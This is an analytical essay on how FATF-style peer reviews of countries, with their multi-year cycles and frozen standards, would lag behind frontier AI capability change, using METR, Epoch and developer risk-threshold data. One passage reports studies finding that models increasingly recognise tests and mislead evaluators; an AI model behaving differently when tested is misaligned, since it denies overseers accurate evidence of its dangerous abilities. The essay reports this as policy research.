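# Multi-year peer review cycles and the pace of AI capability change

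## Peer review of countries and the AI safety obligations it would check

In a peer review of a country, experts from other countries assess its laws and practice against a shared standard. Governments use the method in fields such as money laundering, where one country's weak rules do damage elsewhere and no world authority can order that country to improve. An international body publishes the experts' report, and other governments, banks or trading partners put pressure on the country through their response. Reviewing every member country takes years. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering, took about a decade to complete each of its earlier rounds of reviews.

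Since 2023, several researchers have proposed checking national AI safety rules in a similar way. Their proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any time, which developers replace within months. A slow review could therefore describe a country's rules accurately and still be of little use to someone deciding today whether to rely on them. How serious this problem is depends on how the reviews work. Most of the AI proposals borrow from the FATF's reviews, so the discussion starts with those.

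### How the FATF reviews a country

The FATF writes its own standard, 40 Recommendations on the laws, powers and institutions a country needs to combat money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. More than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to it, by the FATF's count. The FATF also writes the Methodology, the guide assessors follow when they apply the Recommendations to a country.

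The FATF calls its peer reviews mutual evaluations. *Mutual Evaluations*, its outline of the procedure, says a complete one takes up to 18 months. The FATF trains national experts from its members, regional sister bodies and observer organisations, and its President picks a team from that pool without input from the country under review. The team first spends about four months reading the country's laws and regulations, then decides where to concentrate, visits the country and finishes a draft report. The government may comment on the draft and meet the assessors face to face, and independent reviewers also read it, but the assessors alone decide the text and the ratings they propose. These go to the Plenary, the meeting of all members, which is held three times a year. Only a consensus of the other members can overrule a proposed rating, so a government cannot raise its rating with the support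 of just one or two allies. The country bears the burden of proof throughout.

Each report contains two sets of ratings. The first covers technical compliance, which is whether the required laws and institutions exist and are in force. Assessors rate this for every Recommendation, on a scale from non-compliant to compliant. The second covers effectiveness, which is whether those laws and institutions achieve their purpose in practice. Assessors rate the country from low to high on 11 "immediate outcomes", which are results that a working system should deliver.

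The FATF used to assess mainly countries' laws. It now puts more weight on effectiveness because, it says, experience showed that having the laws was not enough. CoinGeek, a trade outlet for the digital currency business, reported FATF figures that suggest how far effectiveness can lag behind the laws: 76% of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36% in 2012, while effectiveness stood at 21%. A trade outlet's summary is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but a gap of that kind fits the FATF's reasons for the change. The current method also sends assessors to the areas of highest risk, so that they do not look only at lower-risk areas where, the FATF notes, investigations and convictions are easier to get.

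Anyone designing a review of AI rules faces the same choice, which affects how quickly the review can be done. Reviewers can read a new statute quickly, but to show that a regulator uses it they need a visit and some record of cases, and a six-month-old law has hardly any record.

A round is one pass in which every member is reviewed once under the same method, and the interval is the time between two full reviews of the same country. The common method makes a rating for Belgium comparable with one for Malaysia. The FATF began its fifth round in 2024 and plans a six-year cycle, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022). Under the procedures in FATF (2022), a country's place in the review order depends on how old its last assessment is, how high its risks are, and how large its economy and financial sector are.

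Between full reviews, countries submit further reports and can be re-rated. A country has three years after its evaluation to fix the deficiencies, and if it fails, the FATF can raise its concerns publicly. When the Plenary adopted the reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025, FATF (2025) explained that countries in the new round would get a list of "Key Recommended Actions" to complete within those three years. Countries with the most serious shortcomings can end up on the FATF's public "black" and "grey" lists of high-risk and monitored jurisdictions.

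### Proposals for a similar review of AI rules

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched four possible institutions. One, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international safety standards, help governments implement them and "possibly" monitor compliance. They left the monitoring open because it can be more or less intrusive. The mildest form is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Reviews of whole jurisdictions, like those by the FATF and the UN's aviation and shipping organisations, are somewhat more intrusive, and inspections of large data centres, modelled on nuclear safeguards, would be more intrusive still. They warned that more intrusive monitoring may make agreement harder to reach.

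Ho and colleagues also saw a timing problem, but in setting standards rather than in reviewing countries. International standard-setting tends to be slow, and when they wrote, frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They suggested that the organisation work with faster expert bodies and that smaller groups of states deal with urgent risks first.

A fuller design came from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, who proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, as opposed to firms or AI projects. It would check whether a country had written the international standards into its law and whether it could reliably enforce them, probably with an assessment of outcomes like the FATF's. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketched, national law would require licences for three things:

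- developing and deploying frontier models above a set amount of training computation (their example was 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs);
- firms that train models on a large scale;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips.

National regulators would oversee the firms, partly because international inspectors with deep access to the leading developers might spread technical secrets. A country without the means to build a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor the firms for it.

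States would enforce certification through trade. They would bar goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips. Aviation already has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can prohibit a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it does not. Tying certification to trade makes an outdated finding matter more, because a certified country that lets its AI regulator weaken keeps its market access until the next review.

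*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a related arrangement modelled on nuclear institutions. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national regulatory regimes for frontier AI, and only countries with a certified regime could import state-of-the-art chips. Belfield expected that building such institutions might take years or decades.

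The G7 launched its AI initiative, the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2023 and followed it in October with principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar makes a more modest argument for copying the FATF than the title suggests. He notes that the FATF also began as a G7 project, in 1989, and now has 40 members, including China. He wants the Hiroshima process to grow in the same way and to adopt similar regional bodies. He also wants it to have a network like the FATF's national financial intelligence units, made up of the government institutes that test AI models.

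Shankar's proposal has the FATF in its title but stops short of recommending the FATF's periodic assessments of countries, which he lists among the elements that "do not easily apply" to AI safety. An FATF listing hurts a country because it can reduce the flow of money into it. The AI equivalent would be limiting access to advanced models or cloud computing, and he thinks the G7 would first need much closer agreement on AI policy and data protection. He also mentions the complaint that the FATF is sometimes slow to respond to new methods of financial crime.

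### What exists in late 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, but the reports come from companies and other organisations rather than states. The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Version 2.0 followed in May 2026. Organisations can now submit at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year, a much shorter cycle than the FATF's. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version when OECD (2026) announced it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic and Google had pledged to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct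 implementation*, but neither was on the May 2026 list.

The scheme has no assessor. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The OECD publishes each organisation's report on itself and analyses the reports as a group, but it does not certify any of them.

States would be accountable under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatures two years later, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*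 (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one, by the European Union in May 2026. Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties would interpret it and follow how states carry it out. The conference would have up to 12 months to agree its rules of procedure, according to an EU text on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. Any monitoring is thus some way off, and it would cover human rights and democracy across AI in general, which overlaps only in part with the safety of frontier models.

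UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, helps governments assess their own readiness to implement its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI, which summarises research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives governments a forum. None of the three has the job of grading an individual country's frontier safety law.

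Outside researchers have come closest to such a review. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the legal texts of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They recorded each jurisdiction's provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The study resembles the technical-compliance half of a mutual evaluation, but without the visit, the ratings or the participation of governments. It also leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Schwab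 and colleagues point out that existing trackers, such as the OECD's with its 89 state profiles, often list a country's laws and policies but not what they require of whom.

As of October 2026, no international body appears to rate countries on their frontier AI safety rules. Evidence on how often to review countries therefore has to come from reviews in other fields.

### What a review would check, and how late

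Such a review would cover roughly five kinds of duty. Four fall on companies, which would have to publish a safety framework (a document explaining how they will find and contain dangerous capabilities in their models), test the models for those capabilities, report serious incidents to an authority, and let independent auditors check their claims. The fifth falls on the state, which needs a regulator with legal powers and enough competent staff to use them. Belfield's list of company duties overlaps with this one and adds notice to the government before a large training run, information about security against theft, and reports on large data centres. For each duty, assessors could ask about both technical compliance and effectiveness. For incident reporting, this means checking whether the law defines an incident, a deadline and a recipient, and whether reports arrive in practice and anyone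 acts on them. Sometimes a weakness is clear from the legal text alone. Almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacked the power to act on what it found.

Assessors leave changes made after a cut-off date out of their review. If a country repeals its incident-reporting duty the week after that date, the published report will still credit the country with the duty. The error does not grow as the finding ages (its age is the time between the cut-off date and the day someone relies on it). Readers learn of the repeal only when a later report or a follow-up takes it into account.

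The law might instead stay the same while a developer releases a model with a dangerous ability that the country's testing rules do not cover. A new review may not be enough in this case, because assessors work from the standard. If the standard does not mention the ability, they can give the country the top rating in good faith. Governments may have to rewrite the standard before assessors can take the ability into account.

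For a given review timetable, the quantity to measure is the detection delay, the time between a change in AI or in the law and the first published country finding that takes it into account.

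## How old a FATF finding is when it is read

A FATF report can omit a change in a country because assessors stop taking in new material months before publication, and because the report then remains the latest full account of the country until the next evaluation. The FATF's timetable is detailed enough to calculate both delays.

### The interval between evaluations

FATF delegates agreed on the six-year round in March 2022, according to an FATF statement that Politicsweb reprinted, and the round is due to end in June 2031. In an April 2022 leaflet, the FATF presented the cut from an average of ten years mainly as a way to keep pressure on governments, saying that a shorter cycle and stricter follow-up would make them "stay focused" on acting against illicit finance.

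Although a round lasts six years, the gap between two reports on the same country can be longer or shorter, because the FATF can change the order of countries from one round to the next. Under the procedures in FATF (2024), a country's new evaluation should ideally come five to 11 years after its previous one. If the country had a fifth-year follow-up assessment, the FATF counts from that instead, so two full evaluations can be more than 11 years apart and still be within the limit.

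Some past gaps between assessments were longer. The FATF approved Argentina's report at the 2024 meeting that completed the fourth round, 14 years after the country's previous assessment, according to The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring*.

The scheduling limits were already in the version of the procedures that FATF (2022) released before the round began. The deadlines below come from the October 2024 edition. The FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026, so some deadlines may have changed.

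### One evaluation from submission to publication

At least 18 months before the plenary that will discuss the report, the country and the FATF's secretariat agree on a schedule. The secretariat then assembles a team, usually five or six experts, with at least one each for law, finance and law enforcement. It also invites other countries to describe how well the country under review cooperates with them. The main steps after that are:

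| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 weeks before the visit | The country submits its account of its laws, institutions and risks |
| 20 weeks before the visit | Assessors send the country a first draft on technical compliance |
| 16 weeks before the visit | The country submits its evidence of effectiveness |
| 12 weeks before the visit | Assessors send a second draft on technical compliance, with preliminary ratings, to the country and to independent reviewers |
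| Visit | Assessors spend 13 to 16 working days in the country |
| 24 weeks before the plenary | The country receives the first draft of the full report |
| 16 weeks before the plenary | The country and the reviewers receive the second draft |
| 9 weeks before the plenary | Assessors and government meet face to face |
| 6 weeks before the plenary | All members receive the report |
| Plenary | Members discuss and adopt the report |
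| Up to 6 weeks after the plenary | The FATF ordinarily publishes the report |

The plenary is held at least 29 weeks after the visit ends. With 28 weeks before the visit, about three weeks for the visit and six weeks for publication, the whole sequence takes 66 weeks, or about 15 months.

The team drafts its analysis of the country's laws twice before it arrives, so it can spend most of the nine or ten days of meetings on effectiveness.

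FATF assessors concentrate on Recommendations where the country has changed its rules or institutions since its last report, or where the FATF has changed the standard. For the others, the secretariat carries over the analysis from the earlier report or follow-up. Even a recent report can therefore contain legal analysis that another team wrote years before. FATF procedures let assessors reopen a Recommendation when other changes in the country cast doubt on the old rating. Carrying over old analysis would be riskier for AI, because new models can make a rule inadequate even if the rule hasn't changed.

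Much of the time after the visit is spent collecting comments. Assessors take about five weeks to write the first full draft, and the country has four weeks to respond. The assessors then revise for four weeks, after which the country and the reviewers have three weeks to comment on the second draft. Later, all members have two weeks to send written comments. These three comment periods total nine weeks.

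After the plenary, members, observers and regional bodies have two weeks to report serious problems of quality or consistency. The FATF then publishes the report unless at least two of them raise the same specific concern.

The FATF's procedures leave "no scope" for shortening the work after the visit, so an evaluation that needs an extra month or two has to start earlier. They allow a shorter period only in exceptional cases and with the country's consent. This caution is understandable given how much a bad rating can hurt a country, but it means most of the delay before publication is deliberate.

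### Separate cut-off dates for the facts and the standard

Assessors count a law only if it is in force by the end of the visit. They can describe a bill that is still before parliament and base recommendations on it, but it cannot affect the ratings. The statistics and case studies they use to judge effectiveness must also be complete by then. If the FATF publishes the report six weeks after the plenary, the facts in it are therefore at least 35 weeks (about eight months) old when it comes out.

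The cut-off for the standard comes much earlier. The FATF assesses a country against the Recommendations and the Methodology as they stood when the country's first submission was due, and the October 2024 procedures set that date according to the plenary:

- for a February plenary, 1 November of the calendar year two years before;
- for a June plenary, 1 March of the previous year;
- for an October plenary, 1 July of the previous year.

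Each date falls between 15 and 16 months before the meeting. Publication adds six weeks, so the standard behind a new report is about 17 months old. Some freeze is hard to avoid, because a government cannot document its compliance with a text that keeps changing. But the freeze may not need to last through the visit and all the drafting.

The freeze does not apply to interpretations of the standard, so the FATF can clarify an existing duty faster than it can add a new one. When the Plenary decides how to read an existing Recommendation, the decision takes effect at once and applies to every later report, but it does not automatically lead to a reassessment of countries that already have their report.

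The reports adopted so far in the new round show the delay. The FATF published its reports on Belgium and Malaysia in December 2025 and adopted those on Austria, Italy and Singapore at its next plenary (FATF, 2026). It adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye in June (FATF, 2026) and those on Mexico and the United States at its October 2026 plenary, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The table's dates for the standard follow from the 2024 rule, and its publication dates after the first row are the FATF's plans.

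| Countries | Date of the standard | Report adopted | Publication | Age of the standard at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Malaysia | 1 July 2024 | October 2025 | December 2025 | 17–18 months |
| Austria, Italy, Singapore | 1 November 2024 | February 2026 | April–May 2026 | 17–19 months |
| Canada, Türkiye | 1 March 2025 | June 2026 | September–October 2026 | 18–20 months |
| Mexico, United States | 1 July 2025 | October 2026 | December 2026 | 17–18 months |

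Publication six weeks after adoption looks optimistic for some of these. For Canada and Türkiye, the FATF planned on at least ten weeks and possibly 19. Even with the minimum of 29 weeks between visit and plenary, the facts in those two reports would be nine to 11 months old at publication. The ages of eight months for the facts and 17 for the standard are therefore close to the lowest the procedure allows.

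### Calculating the age

Let *c* be the time from the cut-off date to publication, and let *T* be the time from one published report on a country to the next. Assume that *c* is the same for every evaluation. A finding is *c* old when it is published and *c* + *T* old when the next report replaces it. If someone reads the latest report on a random day, its findings will be *c* + *T*/2 old on average.

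The formula also gives the detection delay when full evaluations are the only source of findings. If a country changes a law just before the cut-off date, readers learn of it after *c*. If it changes the law just after that date, the change first appears in the next report, and readers learn of it after *c* + *T*. For changes spread evenly over the interval, the average delay is *c* + *T*/2.

With *c* at eight months for the facts and 17 months for the standard, the ages in months are:

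| Interval (*T*) | Facts: range | Facts: average | Standard: range | Standard: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 months | 8–128 | 68 | 17–137 | 77 |
| 72 months | 8–80 | 44 | 17–89 | 53 |
| 12 months | 8–20 | 14 | 17–29 | 23 |

Moving from ten years to six takes two years off the average age of a finding once countries reach the six-year interval. A reader will still rely, on average, on facts from more than three and a half years earlier and on a standard from more than four years earlier. If a country waits the full 11 years between reports, its findings will be nearly 12 years old by the time new ones replace them.

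The age never falls below *c*, however short the interval. Even if the FATF published a new report on every country each day, using its present procedure, each report would describe the facts of eight months before and apply a standard from 17 months before. Cutting preparation by a month lowers the average age by a month, twice as much as cutting the interval by a month. At ten-year intervals, preparation time hardly matters, because the interval accounts for almost all of the age. At one-year intervals, preparation accounts for eight months of the facts' average age of 14 months, and 17 months of the standard's average age of 23 months.

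Moving an AI review from annual to half-yearly evaluations would therefore gain little. It would cut the average age of findings by three months, but shortening the preparation by three months would do the same without doubling the number of evaluations. Even annual evaluations would be awkward under the FATF's procedure, which takes about 15 months from submission to publication. A country would have to submit material for its next evaluation before it had seen the final report on the last one.

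The average depends on when people use the reports. If banks and governments mostly read them in the weeks after publication, they rely on younger findings than the table shows. The average is a fair guide for a trade rule that depends on a country's current certificate, like the ones in Trager and colleagues' proposal, because such a rule would apply every day.

Much the same minimum probably applies to the FATF's regional sister bodies. The FATF says they use the core of its procedures, and their new round also began in 2024, as set out in the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023).

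### Why a round takes six years

Under the FATF procedures, the schedule depends mainly on how many reports each plenary can discuss and on the need to finish the round in a reasonable time. The three plenaries each year normally discuss two or three reports each, or six to nine in total. With about 40 members, a round would take roughly four and a half to nearly seven years.

The present pace leaves little room for delay. The first four plenaries with reports from the new round adopted nine. If the FATF keeps to three plenaries a year, 18 will have discussed reports by June 2031, counting the one in October 2025. At that rate, they would adopt 40 or 41 reports, almost exactly the number of members. A few postponed evaluations, or a new member that needs its own, could push the round past its end date.

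The time available at plenaries limits how often the FATF can review its members. The discussion of one report takes three to four hours on average. Reviewing 40 members every year would mean discussing 13 or 14 reports at each plenary, which would take around 40 to 55 hours. The plenaries of 2026 lasted three days and had other business, such as changes to the standard and the lists of high-risk countries. The FATF could approve more reports in writing, as it already does for many follow-up reports, but this would reduce peer pressure, because other governments question the assessors and the country during the face-to-face discussion.

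The FATF also needs enough experts. With five or six assessors on each team, 40 evaluations require 200 to 240 places, or about 33 to 40 a year over six years. Doing all 40 evaluations annually would require 200 to 240 places a year, plus three reviewers for each report. Most assessors come from national authorities and have other work to do. Members must contribute a minimum amount of staff time during the round and face a charge if they fall short, which suggests that the FATF does not expect many volunteers.

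Outside help makes up some of the shortage. The FATF expects the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank to lead five or six evaluations in a round, about one a year, and the IMF led Austria's. The FATF then needs to find fewer assessors, but it saves no plenary time because the Plenary still has to approve each report.

An AI review with a similar membership would face the same limits if it required a full report and a plenary debate for every country. Experts might be even harder to recruit, since developers and national AI institutes compete for people who can evaluate frontier models. A review body could move faster if it had fewer members or did not send every report to a meeting of all governments.

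### What follow-up adds after three years

A country has three years to address its Key Recommended Actions. The FATF also expects it to improve its weak technical-compliance ratings and adapt its rules to any changes in the standard within that time. The procedures equate the three years with ten plenary cycles, but at three cycles a year, ten take 40 months.

The country's ratings determine how closely others check its progress. In regular follow-up, which is the default, the country assesses its own progress on effectiveness. Other members receive this self-assessment, but follow-up experts do not analyse it and the FATF does not publish it. Experts from other countries do examine any technical-compliance rating the country wants raised, as well as its compliance with Recommendations that have changed.

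A country enters enhanced follow-up if it receives even one non-compliant rating, or a low effectiveness rating on any of the 11 outcomes. Experts then analyse its progress on all of the Key Recommended Actions, but they do not re-rate effectiveness as a whole. The FATF returns to all 11 outcomes only in the next full evaluation, so the ratings that show whether a system works go longest without an update.

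For technical compliance, follow-up is faster than a full evaluation. The cut-off date is the deadline for the country's submission, which falls six months before the plenary in regular follow-up and eight months before it in enhanced follow-up. Experts apply the version of the Methodology in force on that deadline, so the rules they use are much more recent than those behind a full report.

Follow-up also determines how long a change in the standard can go without a finding on a given country. Suppose the FATF adds a duty the day after the freeze for one country. The evaluation does not cover the new duty, and the plenary adopts the report about 15 months later. Follow-up experts first consider the duty three years after adoption. The first finding on it therefore comes about 51 months after the change, or closer to 55 months if the FATF schedules the follow-up report for the tenth plenary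 after adoption. Without follow-up, the first finding would come with the next full evaluation, more than seven years after the change on a six-year interval.

The FATF reported, for example, that in June 2026 it amended Recommendation 6 so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid. If the amendment applied at once and the freeze dates have not changed, it came just in time for countries with a plenary discussion in October 2027, which are assessed against the standard as it stands on 1 July 2026. The first reports to take it into account would appear around December 2027, about 18 months after the change. Countries on the June 2027 agenda would miss it because their standard froze on 1 March 2026. Their first finding on the amended rule would come in follow-up, 48 or 52 months after the change, in June 2030 if the interval is three years or October 2030 if it is ten plenaries.

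The difference between 18 months and four years or more matters for any duty that every country must meet at about the same time. Eighteen months after the standard changes, a few countries have a published finding on the change. Comparing all the members takes much longer, and until then the reports apply different versions of the standard to different countries.

The FATF checks on countries with the weakest systems more often. Low effectiveness on six of the 11 outcomes, for example, is enough to send a country to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF body that handles the most serious cases. A country under the group's active review usually has one year to act before it must report. If important work remains, the country agrees to a new plan and normally reports at every second plenary. The FATF updates its public lists at each plenary. ABC Color's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa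 de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026) reports that the FATF took Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo off the grey list in October 2026 after visits to check their progress.

A finding under this process may be only months old, but it covers the items in the country's plan, not its whole system. The Tribune reported that at the same plenary, the FATF agreed to look separately at virtual-asset rules in the jurisdictions where they matter most.

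Follow-up is better at detecting improvement than decline. A government that has strengthened a law can ask for a higher rating and has an incentive to do so. One that has weakened a law must list the change in its follow-up report, but the ordinary process does not require experts to re-rate the Recommendation unless the standard has also changed. If a country repeals a duty just after the assessors leave and nobody pursues it, the old rating could stand until the next full report, about 80 months later on a six-year interval. The Plenary can order a new review when it learns that a country's compliance has fallen significantly, but members or the secretariat must first notice the decline.

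## How much frontier AI changes within one review cycle

The delays in the FATF's procedure, at least eight months for the facts and 17 months for the standard, would do little harm if frontier AI changed slowly. Several organisations measure how fast it changes, so a review body could use their measures instead of building its own.

### Measures a reviewer could use

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each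 task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *β* is how sharply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

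In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's fit for the period after 2023 gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*. METR published the newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

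A measure that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over the delays in the FATF's procedure, this gives:

| Doubling time | Growth in 8 months (age of the facts) | Growth in 17 months (age of the standard) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4.7-fold | 26-fold |
| 4 months | 4-fold | 19-fold |
| 7 months | 2.2-fold | 5.4-fold |

Even at the old rate, the horizon would more than double between the assessors' visit and publication. The trend is based on only a few years of data, too little to project it across a six-year interval.

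Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's figures, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version that OpenAI tracks, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A point has no obvious practical meaning, but the technology writer Ramez Naam notes a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 to 16.4 points a year correspond to a doubling every 3.7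 to 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's own figure, but the agreement is limited confirmation because the conversion relies on METR's data.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well models can hack. Its tests range from single exercises to simulated company networks, in which a model has to complete a long chain of steps. These tests relate more closely than a general index to a danger that governments want to prevent, but they stop being informative once models pass them easily, which may be happening. In December 2026, a headline on the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI reported that OpenAI models had passed what it called the hardest UK cybersecurity test. A headline is weak evidence, and this one gives no success rate that a reviewer could compare with those of later models.

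Developers also set risk thresholds for themselves and announce when a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open new routes. These announcements are convenient for reviewers because each has a date and usually brings extra safeguards, but the company is judging its own model, often under uncertainty. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards in 2025 to stop their models from helping with biological or chemical weapons, although the companies could not prove that the models posed this risk.

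### What a standard frozen in August 2025 would have missed

Suppose a review body had frozen its standard in August 2025. On the FATF's schedule, the report would come out around January 2027. Much of what its readers would want to know about happened in between:

| Measure | August to October 2025 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for the best model | Just over two hours | About a working week |
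| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | About 25% solved | 98% on a revised version of its hardest tier |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold | No model at High | Critical |
| OpenAI's AI self-improvement threshold | No model at High | High |
| OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold | High, as a precaution | High |

A working week is about 17 times as long as GPT-5's horizon, but this ratio is less precise than it looks because METR enlarged its task suite twice in between. After the first change, in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and each moved somewhat. The 2026 FrontierMath score is OpenAI's own claim from the launch of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

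OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to the system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.3-Codex. Seven months later, in September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and was OpenAI's first released model at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The blogger Zvi quotes the ratings from that model's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

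A standard written in August 2025 could reasonably have concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, because developers had just added safeguards against them. Assessors who applied it in 2026 might never have asked whether a country requires tests for AI self-improvement. The standard would have stayed much more current on biological risk. OpenAI's rating of that risk is the same as in 2025, and Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biological tests fell slightly.

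The tests also became less dependable. In October 2025, evidence that models could recognise a test and mislead the people running it came from a few studies, mostly in laboratory settings. By February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go undetected. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, according to the system card that Zvi quotes. A country that kept the same testing requirement, with every developer complying, might therefore have learned less from the results in 2026 than in 2025.

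### An annual report that was too slow

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a trial of a yearly cycle. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to give policymakers a shared account of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate members of its advisory panel. The report summarises research but doesn't rate countries or recommend policies.

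The first edition appeared in January 2025, when "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were new and their importance was uncertain. Nine months later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described them as background infrastructure that millions of people used every day. The team published a shorter Key Update on 15 October 2025 rather than wait for the next annual edition, according to the Australian Government's *First key update* (2025).

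In the foreword to that update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025, *International AI Safety Report*) explained that it was needed because AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes happening within weeks. The update covered what had changed most, which was capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight. The best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from more than 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. On METR's measure, the horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year.

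A second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Government, *Second key update*, 2025). Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that developers had better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their output, but that it was often uncertain how well these prevented harm. This update was arguably the more useful of the two for a review of countries, because rules that require safeguards depend on knowing which ones work.

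The updates shortened both the interval between publications and the time needed to prepare each one. The Humanity's Last Exam figure was from August 2025 and was published in mid-October, so it was about two months old, much newer than the facts in a new FATF report. The writers kept their international advisory panel while working at this pace. Their job was easier than that of FATF assessors, though, because they described one global frontier instead of reviewing each country.

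For the second full edition, published in February 2026, the team dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and added forecasts and scenarios. One of the edition's headline findings was that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If "reliably" means about 80% of the time, this finding was soon out of date. According to Naam, METR's 80% horizon reached four hours in early 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

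The faster pace does not seem to have lasted. In June 2026 the Australian Government still counted two Key Updates, and no third appears to have followed by December. Readers also add delay by relying on editions months after publication. In September 2026 the Kenyan newspaper The Standard covered a release of the February edition at Daystar University (*AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*) and repeated the edition's count of at least 700 million weekly AI users, without a newer figure.

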